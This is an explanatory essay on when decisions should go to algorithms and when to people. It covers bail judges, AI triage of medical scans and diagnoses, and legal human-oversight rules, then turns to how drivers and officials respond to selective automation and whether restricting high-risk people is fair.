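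Most bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations still made worse decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. The recommendations did influence them, as release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. But advice can make weak experts as good as the algorithm only if they know when to follow it, and these judges were mostly wrong when they overrode it.

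Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on what happened to the people they released, and teaching them which facts to consider before overriding the algorithm. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to require bail, while the weaker ones put more weight on race. Some of the stronger judges' knowledge could also be built into the algorithm. That would improve decisions in every courtroom, including those of judges who lose their discretion, but it would also reduce the stronger judges' advantage over the algorithm and weaken the case for exempting them.

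## Should AI take the hardest cases or the easiest?

A program that is better than doctors on average may still be worse on some cases. Dividing the work by case assigns each one to whichever is likely to handle it better, and nobody has to decide which doctors or judges are weak. Most systems now in use give AI the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people. This is often sensible, but difficulty alone is a poor way to divide the work, because some cases that are hard for people are easy for a program, and vice versa.

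### Ranking cases by who makes fewer mistakes

In 2019, Raghu and colleagues proposed a method called algorithmic triage, which ranks cases by the predicted chance of human error minus the predicted chance of machine error and gives the machine those at the top. The planner tries different cutoffs for how many cases the machine takes and keeps the one with the fewest errors overall.

In this invented example, a clinic has 100 eye scans of each of four kinds.

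| Kind of scan | Doctors' errors | Program's errors | Errors prevented by using the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint early disease | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Clear photograph of a healthy eye | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Obvious disease in a badly lit photograph | 2 | 12 | −10 |
| Rare disease | 35 | 45 | −10 |

Doctors alone make 82 errors on the 400 scans, and the program alone makes 75. If the program reads the first two kinds of scan and doctors read the others, the total falls to 55. The program then reads the scans with faint early disease, which doctors find hardest, and doctors read the badly lit photographs, which they find easiest.

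Suppose the clinic instead gives the program the two kinds of scan on which it makes the fewest errors, the healthy eyes and the badly lit photographs. The total rises to 90, which is worse than using doctors alone, because doctors are even more reliable than the program on the badly lit photographs.

In the real eye-scan study, the program was more likely to err than doctors on only about 5% of the images. To find these images in advance, Raghu and colleagues trained two small neural networks. One predicted where doctors would disagree with each other, as a sign that a doctor was likely to be wrong, and the other predicted where the main program would disagree with the doctors. Using these predictions to divide the images between the program and the doctors produced the error rate of about 3.5% mentioned earlier. Ranking the images by actual rather than predicted error rates gave much better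 results. Predicting who would make a mistake was therefore a weak point, and improving those predictions may be a better research goal than making the program slightly more accurate.

### Why AI usually gets the easy cases

The simplest way to divide cases uses only the program's confidence. If the program gives a patient a probability *m* of having the disease, its uncertainty is *m*(1 − *m*), which is 0.25 when *m* is 50% and about 0.01 when *m* is 99%. The clinic automates the cases with the lowest uncertainty. It doesn't have to predict doctors' errors, and the program already calculates *m*.

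This shortcut worked fairly well on the eye scans. It picked out 35% of the images on which the program made no errors, compared with 44% when Raghu and colleagues used the two extra networks. It also beat doctors alone and the program alone. It can fail as it did in the invented example, but only when doctors are clearly better on cases where the program is confident.

Easy cases are also common, so automating them saves a lot of time. Suppose a clinic has 900 easy scans that take a doctor one minute each and 100 hard ones that take five. Automating the easy scans frees 900 minutes, enough for a second doctor to read every hard scan with 400 minutes to spare. If the second reading prevents ten errors, automation reduces errors by ten even if the program is only as accurate as doctors on the easy scans. Giving the program the hard scans instead frees only 500 minutes, but it would be the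 better choice if the program made 25 fewer errors on them than doctors do. A planner has to compare how many errors each option would prevent, which depends partly on how much a second reading helps.

Some programs already clear patients without a doctor. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, which checks eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy. It refers patients with more than mild disease to a specialist and the others for another screening in a year. ChestLink, which gained European certification in 2022, writes final reports only on chest X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reads the rest.

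### Breast screening

The best evidence on routing medical cases by AI risk score comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the software's scores and the suspicious areas it had marked.

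The number of readings fell by 44% with AI. In groups of almost the same size, radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. False positives hardly changed, at 1.5% of women with AI and 1.4% without.

The trial's main results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening but before the next one is due. The AI group had 82 and the standard group had 93. That is a 12% lower rate, but the true effect could range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse than standard screening, and it did.

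Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. Later rounds of screening should help distinguish these from the cancers worth finding early, because cancers that AI finds early should be missing from the next round.

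MASAI shows that a hospital can give less human attention to low-risk cases without an obvious loss of safety. It doesn't show that AI can clear easy mammograms by itself, since a radiologist looked at every one. It also can't separate the benefit of routing from the benefit of showing radiologists the AI's marks.

A German study called PRAIM tested AI on both the least and the most suspicious mammograms. The software labeled mammograms that it rated as normal with high confidence. It also warned radiologists when they had judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. Among 463,094 women, radiologists who used the software found cancer at a 17.6% higher rate than those who didn't, and the warnings led to 204 of the diagnoses. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. But those 204 cancers are good examples of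 cases that were hard for a person and easy for a machine.

### Routine prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with the company Doctronic in which AI renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention disorders, and injections. The AI is supposed to pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

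Renewing a prescription is usually an easy case because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. AI is unlikely to make a better decision than a doctor, so most of the benefit comes from saving doctors' time and keeping patients from running out of medicine. The danger lies in the few renewals that only look routine, such as when a patient has developed kidney disease since the last prescription or started another drug that makes this one unsafe.

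Under the pilot's rules, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI can work alone. These checks would reveal common errors but not rare ones. Even if doctors found no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 mistakes in 10,000 renewals.

### Automate, assist or leave the case alone

A planner can also show a person the AI's prediction and let them decide. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a method for choosing among automation, assistance and human-only work.

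The method starts with an experiment in which people see the AI's predictions. For each level of AI confidence, the researchers record how often people make the right decision and compare that with how often the AI would be right alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time when it is 95% confident, but people who see its prediction are right only 91% of the time, the AI should decide those cases. If people are right 72% of the time when the AI is only 60% confident, they should keep those cases.

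The planner can use the same results to decide whether to hide some predictions or make them vaguer. The method assumes that people told only that the AI's confidence averages 60% over a group of cases respond as they would to an exact prediction of 60%. Showing no prediction is the extreme case, in which people know only the average for all cases. The planner can therefore estimate the results of many policies from one experiment, without a theory of why people trust or ignore the AI.

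Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this with people checking facts online. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's predictions. Nearly all the benefit came from automation rather than from showing people the predictions.

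An earlier experiment with radiologists pointed to the same conclusion, though medicine differs from online fact-checking. Agarwal, Moehring and two colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average. Assigning a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone was usually better than having the radiologist use the AI's help.

### When AI leaves a case to a doctor

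Sorting by confidence assumes that people handle the remaining cases as well as they would have without AI. Raghu and colleagues made this assumption in their main analysis, which used diagnoses that doctors had made independently. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025).

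Each clinician decided how to treat nine patients with acute respiratory failure, meaning severe trouble breathing. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these. Clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, a random half of the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, while the other half saw only some of them and, in place of the rest, a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Withholding predictions in this way is called selective prediction, and it is meant to protect people from the AI's mistakes.

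The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or the system would have withheld it.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Untreated when treatment was needed | Treated when it wasn't needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| All predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Harmful predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions got rid of nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment. But clinicians still missed 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, about as many as when they saw the wrong predictions. Some may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The conditions that did have predictions may also have come to mind more easily.

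Real systems would probably do worse at choosing which predictions to withhold, because a hospital doesn't have the correct diagnoses in advance. The researchers used those diagnoses to identify the AI's mistakes, so their system withheld every wrong prediction and only a few right ones. But clinicians may learn what a withheld prediction means. Among those who had used such tools before, missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points over working without AI, compared with 13 points among the others. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

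The comparison with no AI is also weak because clinicians always assessed the patients without AI first. If they got tired or careless toward the end of the survey, AI would have looked worse. That can't explain the difference between the two AI groups, who saw their patients at the same stage.

A hospital that automates easy cases should measure how doctors perform on the cases the AI passes to them. Missing a treatable illness can be worse than giving an unnecessary antibiotic, so a system that improves overall accuracy could still harm patients.

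### A larger lead on harder cases

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported results that count against keeping hard cases for people. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system coordinates language models to diagnose patients step by step. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), researchers tested it on 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and on more typical emergency cases.

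| Cases | Physicians correct | MAI-DxO correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 36% | 83% | 47 points |
| More typical | 47% | 80% | 33 points |

The system did about equally well on both sets, while the physicians did much worse on the hard one. If a hospital could use the system for only some patients, ranking by the difference in error would put the very hard cases first. However, the system also had a large lead on the typical cases, so these figures don't support leaving either group to physicians. These averages also don't show how often a physician was right about a patient whom the system got wrong, which a hospital would need to know for triage.

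*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes how a physician or an AI works through each case by choosing which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. This is more realistic than reading a complete summary, because deciding what to ask is a large part of a doctor's job.

The test was still far from hospital practice because the physicians worked alone, whereas several specialists would normally see patients with such unusual illnesses. Access to references made a big difference, since physicians without textbooks or online sources got only 22% of the hard cases right. Nobody tested a team of specialists, which might have narrowed the gap further.

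The journal's cases are also unrepresentative of ordinary patients. Editors choose them because they are puzzling and have a known answer, so a diagnostician who suspects rare diseases will do well. In an ordinary clinic, where most headaches have no serious cause, the same habit could lead to many unnecessary tests. The researchers estimated the cost of the tests, and a cheaper version of the system still got 81% of the hard cases right. But a simulation can't show whether patients would have recovered sooner, or what harm the tests would have done.

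Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a separate comparison in which an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The 12-point gap is about a third of the one on Microsoft's emergency cases, although the models, cases and physicians all differed. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently. That should better show how large the lead is with real patients.

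### The legal case for keeping a person involved

Laws on automated decisions usually sort cases by what is at stake, not by whether a person or an AI makes fewer mistakes. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's AI Act requires that a competent person be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act doesn't generally require a person to make every decision, so it leaves some room to divide cases between people and AI.

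The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting emergency patients and scoring people's credit. They will apply from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

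The case for human oversight rests on more than accuracy. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) sets out the main reasons for oversight before criticizing the policies that require it. An algorithm applies the same rules to everyone and can't adapt to circumstances its designers didn't foresee, whereas a person can listen to an explanation and make an exception. People may also find it dehumanizing to be judged by a machine, and may have no way to challenge its judgment.

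### Do overseers catch mistakes?

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasize human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people, because overseers tend to accept bad recommendations and reject good ones. In one trial of live facial recognition, London police judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Explaining the machine's recommendations doesn't solve the problem, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong answers more.

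This is to be expected, since agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green considers finding those mistakes harder than the original job.

Green's second objection is that oversight makes bad algorithms easier to adopt and shifts the blame when they fail. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. The investigators had been careless, but they hadn't chosen to use a system that the chief admitted was wrong about 96% of the time.

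Overseers sometimes catch mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A program gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Among the families they then visited, investigators opened a case for more than half of the first group but only 15% of the second. The workers had apparently noticed real danger that the displayed score did not reflect.

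Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. The program marked some reports for mandatory investigation, and workers could refuse to investigate these only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all marked reports and 57% of those marked by mistake.

Unlike many overseers, these workers heard the original call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned the job before the program existed. The fault also left the program with wrong data, such as a missing history of welfare involvement, which the workers could find in the records. Mistakes are much harder to spot when the data are right but the program weights them badly. Most bail judges had little information beyond the algorithm's, and their overrides usually made things worse.

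Green would replace the general requirement for human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any human review improves its decisions. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. For case routing, this would mean testing whether people do better on the cases the law reserves for them.

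AI needs to be checked even after it is approved, because software and patients both change. A hospital could ask doctors to recheck a random sample of the cases its AI had cleared, but this works poorly when serious mistakes are rare. If AI cleared 50,000 mammograms and missed a cancer in one of every 1,000, it would miss 50 cancers, and a doctor who rechecked 2% of the mammograms would see only about one of them. Counting the cancers that appear before the next screening, as the Swedish trial did, would reveal far more of them, but only after a year or two.

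## How do people respond when automation depends on their record?

In the example of a hundred drivers, each driver's crash rate stayed the same whatever the policy. But a driver who knows that a bad record leads to a speed limiter may slow down, hide a crash or borrow someone else's car. The judges and officials who decide who gets a limiter, and the companies that sell them, also have their own incentives.

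### A threat or a reward

The prospect of losing control to a device deters bad driving only if drivers dislike the device. Suppose one more offense raises a driver's chance of getting it by 5 percentage points. If the device is a speed limiter that the driver would pay $2,000 to avoid, the offense has an expected cost of $100. Now suppose the device does all the driving, the state pays for it, and a long commute makes it worth $3,000 to the driver. The same offense then has an expected gain of $150, which gives the driver an incentive to offend.

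Automating only the riskiest drivers can make some people more careful and others less so. Few people would crash on purpose to be given an automated car, but someone who hates driving has less reason to be careful or to contest a ticket. The threat of being replaced also becomes a weaker deterrent as the technology improves, because riding in a comfortable automated car isn't much of a punishment.

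Charging for the machine can restore the threat. If the commuter had to pay $4,000 for it, the $3,000 gain would become a $1,000 loss, and the offense would have an expected cost of $50. The state could also offer everyone the machine at the same price, so that a bad record brings no advantage, and rely on fines for deterrence.

Deterrence also depends on which punishment the device replaces. Virginia's offenders tend to choose the limiter over a commute-only license, so offering the limiter may make the law deter other drivers less, even if it stops the offenders from speeding. The threat of an alcohol interlock may also deter people, which could explain part of the fall in deaths after some states required interlocks for all offenders.

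### Harcourt's objection

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2007) that focusing enforcement on a high-risk group can increase total crime. If police watch one group more, they have to watch everyone else less, so total crime rises if the first group barely responds to the change in policing and the others respond a lot.

Suppose a city has 200 high-risk drivers and 800 low-risk ones, and the police can check 100 drivers a month. Without checks, 40% of the high-risk drivers and 10% of the low-risk drivers would commit one dangerous speeding offense each month. Drivers know how likely a check is for their group. Each check on the high-risk group deters 0.1 offenses, and each check on the low-risk group deters 0.4.

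| Whom the police check | Offenses by high-risk drivers | Offenses by low-risk drivers | Total offenses | Offenders caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 80 | 160 | 0 |
| 100 drivers at random | 78 | 48 | 126 | 13 |
| 100 high-risk drivers | 70 | 80 | 150 | 35 |

Targeting catches nearly three times as many offenders as random checks but leads to 24 more offenses. A police chief who counted only the offenders caught would wrongly choose targeting.

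However, the example depends on the two groups responding very differently to random checks, which reduce offending by 40% among low-risk drivers and by only 2.5% among high-risk drivers. If the same chance of a check reduced both groups' offending by the same percentage, each check on a high-risk driver would prevent four times as many offenses, because those drivers offend four times as often. Targeting backfires here only if low-risk drivers are more than four times as responsive in percentage terms. Crash records can't establish that, because they don't show who would slow down under the threat of a check.

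Harcourt's argument is also about deterrence, while a speed limiter physically prevents offenses. If every offender caught gets a limiter, targeting puts about 22 more limiters on the road than random checks do. Those limiters offset the 24 extra offenses if each prevents about 1.1 later offenses. If a driver would otherwise offend in 35% of months, a limiter could prevent about two offenses over six months.

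A planner can avoid much of the problem by checking drivers at random and using their records only to decide who gets a device. Low-risk drivers are then as likely to be checked as everyone else.

### Feeling safer

A driver may become less careful once the device is in the car. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone or something else bears the consequences of a mistake. Risk compensation is broader and means taking more risks because one feels safer, even if one would bear the consequences oneself. If a device reduces crashes by 20% when driving stays the same, a driver who responds by driving 25% more dangerously cancels the benefit, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

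The best-known test used antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking in a hard stop so that the driver can still steer. *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, by Aschenbrenner and Biehl, describes how researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without the brakes. The crash data covered 1981 to 1983, and data on the drivers' behavior and attitudes followed in 1985 and 1986. The researchers hypothesized that more careless driving would cancel the brakes' benefit in the long run. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

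Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that taxi drivers with and without antilock brakes had similar overall crash rates but different types of crashes. The crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced harm. Random assignment rules out a selection effect.

Later evidence is mixed. Purdue News describes research that tracked drivers in Washington State for five years from 1992, when airbags were quickly becoming common. The researchers concluded that riskier driving was enough to offset the modest benefits of airbags and antilock brakes.

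NHTSA found no clear change in how people drove with antilock brakes on ordinary roads. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speeds of passing cars in Ohio and used their license plates to find out which had antilock brakes. The cars with antilock brakes were slightly faster at every site, but the differences could have been due to chance. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (2002), Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues lent cars to 12 people for two months and disabled the antilock brakes for one of those months. The brakes made no significant difference to speed, following distance or lane changes. Twelve drivers are too few to rule out a small effect, although the same method detected differences between younger and older drivers.

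Mazzae and colleagues also describe an earlier test-track experiment in which people drove faster with antilock brakes after practicing hard stops with them. What drivers know about their cars may explain the difference. In a national survey for NHTSA, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had antilock brakes, so they could hardly have adapted to them. A driver with a court-ordered device always knows it is there, which may make the Munich and test-track results a better guide to selective automation.

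Crash records show that drivers didn't cancel the whole benefit of antilock brakes. NHTSA estimated that the brakes reduced involvement in nonfatal crashes by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks, according to Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009). Federal Register's *Technical Report on the Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars* (2009) reports a net effect on fatal crashes close to zero. Fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 9%, but fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13% and those with other vehicles on wet roads by 12%.

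Nobody has established why more cars ran off the road. Drivers may have gone faster, or they may have swerved in a panic and left the road because the brakes let them keep steering. NHTSA's experiments didn't clearly support either explanation. If the main reason for automating is to protect other people, saving pedestrians while more cars run off the road is an improvement, even though the net effect was zero.

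A device is less vulnerable to risk compensation if it blocks the behavior that drivers would use to compensate. Antilock brakes can make speeding feel safer without preventing it. A speed limiter prevents speeding, although the driver can still follow too closely or stop paying attention. If a machine does all the driving, the driver cannot compensate.

### Improving the score without improving safety

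When keeping control depends on a score, people have a reason to improve the score, whether or not they become safer. A driver who loses points for hard braking can avoid it by leaving more space to the car in front, or by running a yellow light instead of stopping.

Experts can also improve their records by avoiding hard cases. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 easy patients, each with a 2% risk of death, and 20 hard ones, each with a 10% risk. The average risk is 3.6%. The surgeon can lower it to 2% by refusing the hard patients, who may then get a worse surgeon or no operation. Adjusting for difficulty helps, but only if the data include what makes a case hard. Random assignment is more reliable where it is practical. The bail judges who worked in rotation, for example, had little chance to choose their defendants.

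Some people will keep evidence out of their records, such as by paying for a minor crash privately. Others will drive a car without the device. Driving another car is harder to get away with when the restriction applies to the person rather than a single car, which is why Virginia's order covers every car the offender regularly drives. Planners should also expect a score to become less accurate once it has consequences, and keep checking it against outcomes that are harder to manipulate, such as injury claims from other people.

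### When people supply the information themselves

An agency may also need to ask people things it can't easily check, such as how far they drive or whether a medicine makes them drowsy. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) studies decisions that rely on such answers. Its main result is that full automation is never the best choice for a planner who wants to make the worst-case result as good as possible.

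Suppose an algorithm makes every decision, and everyone wants to keep as much control as possible. If one answer leads to more control than another, everyone will give that answer. If people like the results of every answer equally, they have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. They might be honest, and full automation would then give the best result. But the planner can't count on that, and in the worst case the answers are useless.

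Letting a human decide some cases can help, because the human can work out what people's answers really mean. In a version of Iakovlev's simplest example, people are either safe or dangerous. An algorithm decides half the cases, giving full control to those who answer "safe" and none to those who answer "dangerous." People will use both answers only if both are equally attractive, so the human has to do the opposite of the algorithm. That makes sense for the human only if safe people answer "dangerous" and dangerous people answer "safe." This is the only stable outcome in which people give different answers, and it lets the human tell exactly who is dangerous.

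The algorithm then gets all of its own cases wrong. But it sacrifices less accuracy as it takes more of the cases. If the human decides only 1% of them, the algorithm's treatment of the two answers has to differ by only about 1% of the full range.

The algorithm can still use the answers by offering results that people like equally but that suit different types. Iakovlev gives the example of an auditor who scores banks from 0 to 1. A cautious bank might be equally happy with a guaranteed score of 0.25 or a coin toss between 0 and 1. The coin toss averages 0.5, so the auditor can use it for good banks and give bad banks the guaranteed 0.25. Good banks then score higher on average, but bad banks gain nothing by pretending to be good.

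The proof assumes that people lose nothing by answering, that they want the same result whatever the truth is, and that the human interprets the answers correctly. It also leaves out the case where everyone gives the same answer, which none of these arrangements can prevent. The human's share of decisions can be tiny, so the result doesn't support having humans decide most cases.

It also has little bearing on breath tests or crash records, because people have less control over what those show than over their answers. It doesn't address whether a machine should drive the car. The guaranteed gain can be small. In one example, an insurer's payoff was about 0.21 without any information, 0.23 with the best guarantee, and 0.27 under full automation if applicants were honest. An agency that can check people's answers at a reasonable cost should probably do that first.

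### Earning control back

Someone who no longer drives can't show that their driving has improved. Under the insurance formula described earlier, a driver with two crashes in three years has an expected rate of 0.130 crashes a year. If the planner returns control when the estimate falls to 0.10, seven more years of driving without a crash would be enough. But if a machine does all the driving, the estimate stays at 0.130, and a driver wrongly classified as high-risk may never get control back.

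An exit rule sets when and how a person regains control. The simplest is a fixed end date. This prevents a mistake from becoming permanent, but it also returns control to people who haven't improved, as often seems to happen with alcohol interlocks.

Probation returns control for a trial period while a device records the person's driving. A year without a crash is weak evidence of improvement, because a driver with a true rate of 0.20 crashes a year has an 82% chance of going a year without one, compared with 97% for a driver with a rate of 0.03. If half the drivers on probation are still risky, they will make up about 46% of those who finish the year without a crash. Probation therefore has to rely on more frequent events, such as speeding.

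People may also drive unusually well during probation, as insurance customers did while they were monitored. Occasional monitoring at unpredictable times after probation would show more accurately how they normally drive.

A device that leaves the person driving provides more evidence of how they drive than one that takes over. For example, a speed limiter could record how often the driver tries to exceed the cap, and the rule for removing the limiter could require three months with few attempts. Drivers would then have a reason to change their habits while the device is on, which a fixed end date doesn't give them.

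When the problem is a lack of skill, the exit rule can be a test, as it is for sport pilots. But skills may fade without practice, so people tested right after a long period of automation could fail even if they would quickly regain their skills. They should be able to practice with an instructor first.

### Blame and profit

Officials who decide who keeps control may worry more about letting a dangerous person drive than about restricting a safe one. If someone they allowed to keep driving kills a pedestrian, the mistake is obvious, but nobody will know if they restrict someone who would never have crashed.

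An algorithm's recommendation can change who gets the blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could already hear whether a simple checklist rated a defendant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law began recommending that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The checklist calculated risk as before, but the share of these defendants granted bail without a money requirement rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%.

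Part of that increase may have come from the ratings themselves, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation still increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

These results fit the theory that judges felt safer being lenient because they could blame the recommendation if something went wrong. They don't prove it, since some judges may have wanted to follow the legislature's wishes. The effort of overriding the recommendation probably doesn't explain the effect, because a judge only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk," over the phone.

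Fear of blame can also make officials too strict. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who suffers an extra penalty for being wrong after ignoring a recommendation. Suppose restricting a safe driver does 1 unit of harm and leaving a dangerous one in control does 4. An official should restrict a driver whose chance of being dangerous is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If ignoring a recommendation to restrict adds a penalty of 5 when the driver turns out to be dangerous, the official's threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. An official who has good reason to put the chance at 15% will then follow a recommendation to restrict the driver, even though 15% is below the 20% threshold.

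McLaughlin and Spiess suggest recommending the cautious option less often and withholding recommendations when the algorithm is unsure. This could give officials more freedom to use what they know, but they may misinterpret the lack of a recommendation, as some clinicians may have done in the experiment on respiratory failure.

Companies can profit from calling customers high-risk. A company that leases speed limiters earns as much from a safe driver flagged by mistake as from a dangerous one. If it also calculates the risk scores, it has a reason to flag more people and keep the devices on longer. Competition limits this in ordinary insurance, but drivers under a court order may have only one supplier. The agency should therefore have someone else calculate the scores, and test them on records from before the program began, when no device was preventing the crashes the scores are meant to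 predict.

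## Is it fair to take control only from people judged high-risk?

Selective automation restricts far fewer people than automating everyone. In the example of a hundred drivers, perfect sorting takes control from ten and leaves the other ninety alone. Selective automation also puts the burden on the more dangerous drivers. A driver with 0.20 crashes a year exposes others to nearly seven times as much risk as one with 0.03, so it seems fair to ask more of that driver.

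The argument weakens as the planner gets worse at identifying risky drivers. When the planner flagged everyone who had crashed in the past three years, 63% of the flagged drivers were safe drivers who had been unlucky. Automating everyone would have restricted them too, but they can still object that other drivers who are just as safe keep control.

### Conduct and traits

Unlike being 18, a conviction is something drivers can avoid. It also supports a restriction because it helps predict how they will drive and justifies a penalty for what they did. A convicted driver who would never speed again is a false positive, but has still earned the penalty. A careful 18-year-old who gets a speed limiter because other 18-year-olds crash has done nothing to earn it.

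Predicted risk alone doesn't clearly favor restricting people for their conduct over restricting them for traits such as age. In California, being a teenager predicted crashes more strongly than having one major citation, so on risk alone the state would have a better case for restricting teenagers than drivers with a major citation. Anyone who finds that unfair must think that responsibility matters as well as risk.

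Age is easier to defend than most traits as a basis for taking control because nearly everyone is young once. If all drivers under 20 have a limiter, each person gives up the same freedom for the same few years. This defense doesn't work as well for a rule about old age, since people may never get control back. It doesn't work at all for postcodes, because some people spend their whole lives in a high-risk district. The district's risk may also come from its roads rather than from how its residents drive.

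In 2011, the European Union's highest court ruled on the use of one such trait, sex, in insurance pricing, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats. EU law required insurers to charge men and women the same, but it let countries make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The court struck down those exceptions, effective December 21, 2012. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), the court reasoned that an exemption with no time limit conflicted with the law's goal of equal treatment.

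That reasoning doesn't depend on whether the statistics were right. According to JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011), the European insurers' federation objected that the price differences rested on solid actuarial evidence. In *Insurance*, the law firm CMS expected the ruling to make women pay more for car insurance, even though they had a better accident record on average. A careful man, however, would no longer pay extra for other men's crashes.

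The Commission's guidelines on the ruling say that insurers may still use factors that correlate with sex if they are true risk factors in their own right, and that the ruling doesn't affect the use of age or disability. The ruling covers only insurance, so it doesn't decide who may drive. But taking over someone's car is usually a heavier burden than raising their premium, so a trait that is unacceptable for pricing would need a very good justification as a reason to automate.

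Credit scores are harder to classify, because they partly reflect what people do but not how they drive. The FTC (2007), the US consumer-protection agency, found that the versions insurers use predict car insurance claims. African Americans and Hispanics tend to have lower scores, so they probably pay more when insurers use them. Most of the scores' predictive power did not come from standing in for race or ethnicity, and the scores also predicted claims within each group. The agency tried to build a model that predicted claims just as well but with smaller differences between groups, and could not.

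Insurers argue that without credit scores, lower-risk customers would have to subsidize higher-risk ones. The Consumer Federation of America objects in *CFA Urges Pennsylvania To Ban Credit Scores in Personal and Life Insurance* (2026) that people with low scores pay more even if they have a history of safe driving. The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, mentions in *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* a concern that illness or job loss can damage someone's credit without making a claim more likely.

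In testimony about its study, the FTC said it was not clear why credit-based insurance scores predict claims. That uncertainty matters more when deciding who may control a car than when pricing insurance. Unlike a driver warned about speeding, who can slow down, a driver whose credit fell after an illness can't fix it by driving better.

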